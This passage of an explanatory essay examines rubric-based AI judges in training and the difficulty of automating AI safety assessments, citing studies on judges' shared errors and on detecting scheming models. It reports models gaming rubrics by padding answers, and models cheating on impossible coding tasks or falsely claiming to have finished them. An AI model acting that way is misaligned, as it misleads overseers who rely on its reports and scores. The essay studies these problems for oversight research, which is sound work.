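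The training judge's score can't be used to decide when to stop training, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues instead gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the model is learning to follow the rubric. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The method needs no outside judge, but it only measures whether the model is moving towards the rubric, so it would not reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

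*RubricArmor* (2026) deals with such faults by repairing the rubric before training starts. This approach can be combined with remedies that act during training, such as dropout.

### Qualities missing from the list

Even a judge that applied a rubric perfectly would reward the wrong answers if the rubric left out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the same model before training. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when judging without it.

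On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's score rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 overall. Its answers became 2.8 times as long. These changes are roughly what one would expect from rubrics that put 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain. After training, the model satisfied 42.5% of those criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria about errors and things to avoid, down from 51.6%. A physician can list the facts that belong in a good answer, but not every way an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train another model on a rebalanced rubric, so they can't be certain that the imbalance caused the decline.

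Their "rubric-free" judges also used some criteria. Before giving an overall score, they rated five general aspects of each answer, including conciseness and factual correctness, and they had instructions to count false claims. The reversal is therefore partly a disagreement between a list written for the particular question and one that applies to any medical answer. An overseer could use such a disagreement as a warning. If a sample of outputs regularly gets a second verdict that doesn't come from the rubric, the two verdicts will start to differ when the model learns to satisfy the rubric at the expense of everything else. Shah and colleagues' advice to conferences, to keep the separate scores but also ask for an overall verdict, makes sense here too.

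Developers can also add negative criteria that penalise known tricks, but someone has to write each criterion, and usually has to see the trick first.

### What judges cannot check

Some qualities belong on the list of criteria even though judges can't assess them reliably. One is whether a claim is more confident than its evidence allows, which the judges tested by Chen and colleagues often failed to notice. Chen and colleagues also found that pressing a model for accuracy made its claims narrower but more confident. Their explanation is that the model responds to a demand for accuracy as if it were a demand for certainty. A rubric that rewards "accuracy" could therefore make a model overconfident, an error that judges often miss.

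A judge who must score a criterion they cannot assess will still enter a number, perhaps based on a general impression. Marking the criterion as unassessed would be more honest and would prevent readers from mistaking an uninformed 8 for a pass.

Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weaker training judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one, but the kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. The researchers also compared a panel of three models, each from a different company, with human experts. On medical criteria, the models had macro F1 scores of 0.797, 0.806 and 0.809 individually, and 0.805 when a criterion counted as failed only if all three rejected it, so combining them brought no improvement. This alone doesn't prove that the models share mistakes, because unanimity is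 a strict rule and the experts' own errors limit how high any score can go. But the AI judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested clearly did share mistakes.

### Splitting up a safety assessment

These problems would matter most if developers relied on AI agents to work out how to keep the next, more capable AI system safe. Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) that such a plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the work.

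The research has to estimate how likely it is that the next system is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden aim. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they have to test something else, such as its honesty in staged situations, and then judge how well the result predicts its behaviour in general. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

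Agents that learn from human approval will tend to produce work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers miss. Some may not resemble human errors, and some arguments may be too hard for people to follow. There will also be much more research to check. In most fields later work eventually exposes mistakes, but here the correction might come only after somebody has deployed a dangerous system.

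Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can catch most such behaviour today, but the worry is about tasks where they can't.

Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with splitting the assessment into smaller questions. Some of these questions, such as how relevant a particular experiment is, will still need judgement, and experts will disagree about them. The answers are also hard to combine, because their errors are related. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming system. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and none of them works without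 it, the chance is about 10%. An overseer who treated the ten results as separate evidence would be far too confident, even if every study were correct given its assumptions.

The best reply to the first difficulty starts with a point Bowkis and colleagues concede, that splitting is useful as long as people judge each part better than the whole, even if no part is easy. The doctors in Dawes's biopsy example and the models in *TASTE* both judged some parts better than their overall verdicts suggested. Without criteria, the same fallible judges would give only an overall verdict, and if it proved wrong, nobody could tell which step failed.

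Peer review gives this reply only limited support, because reviewers often disagree about individual criteria too. This suggests that narrowing a question doesn't by itself make it easier, although low agreement is not the same as error.

The reply does not resolve the second difficulty, because judging each of ten studies more accurately does not reveal an assumption they all share. A floor rule would help in one respect, since a single alarming result could block deployment instead of being averaged out. But if the studies all have the same blind spot, none of them will produce such a result. The assessment would need at least one criterion that applies to the whole set of studies, such as how many of them would fail if a given assumption were false.

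Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that specialists can answer but other people can't. Non-specialists would judge the work with and without the method, and their judgments would be checked against the specialists' answers to see whether the method helped. Completed research projects that are too recent for a model to have learned about could serve the same purpose. Such tests could measure whether people judge the parts better than the whole. Conference reviews can't be used to measure this because they contain no independent record of the right answer.
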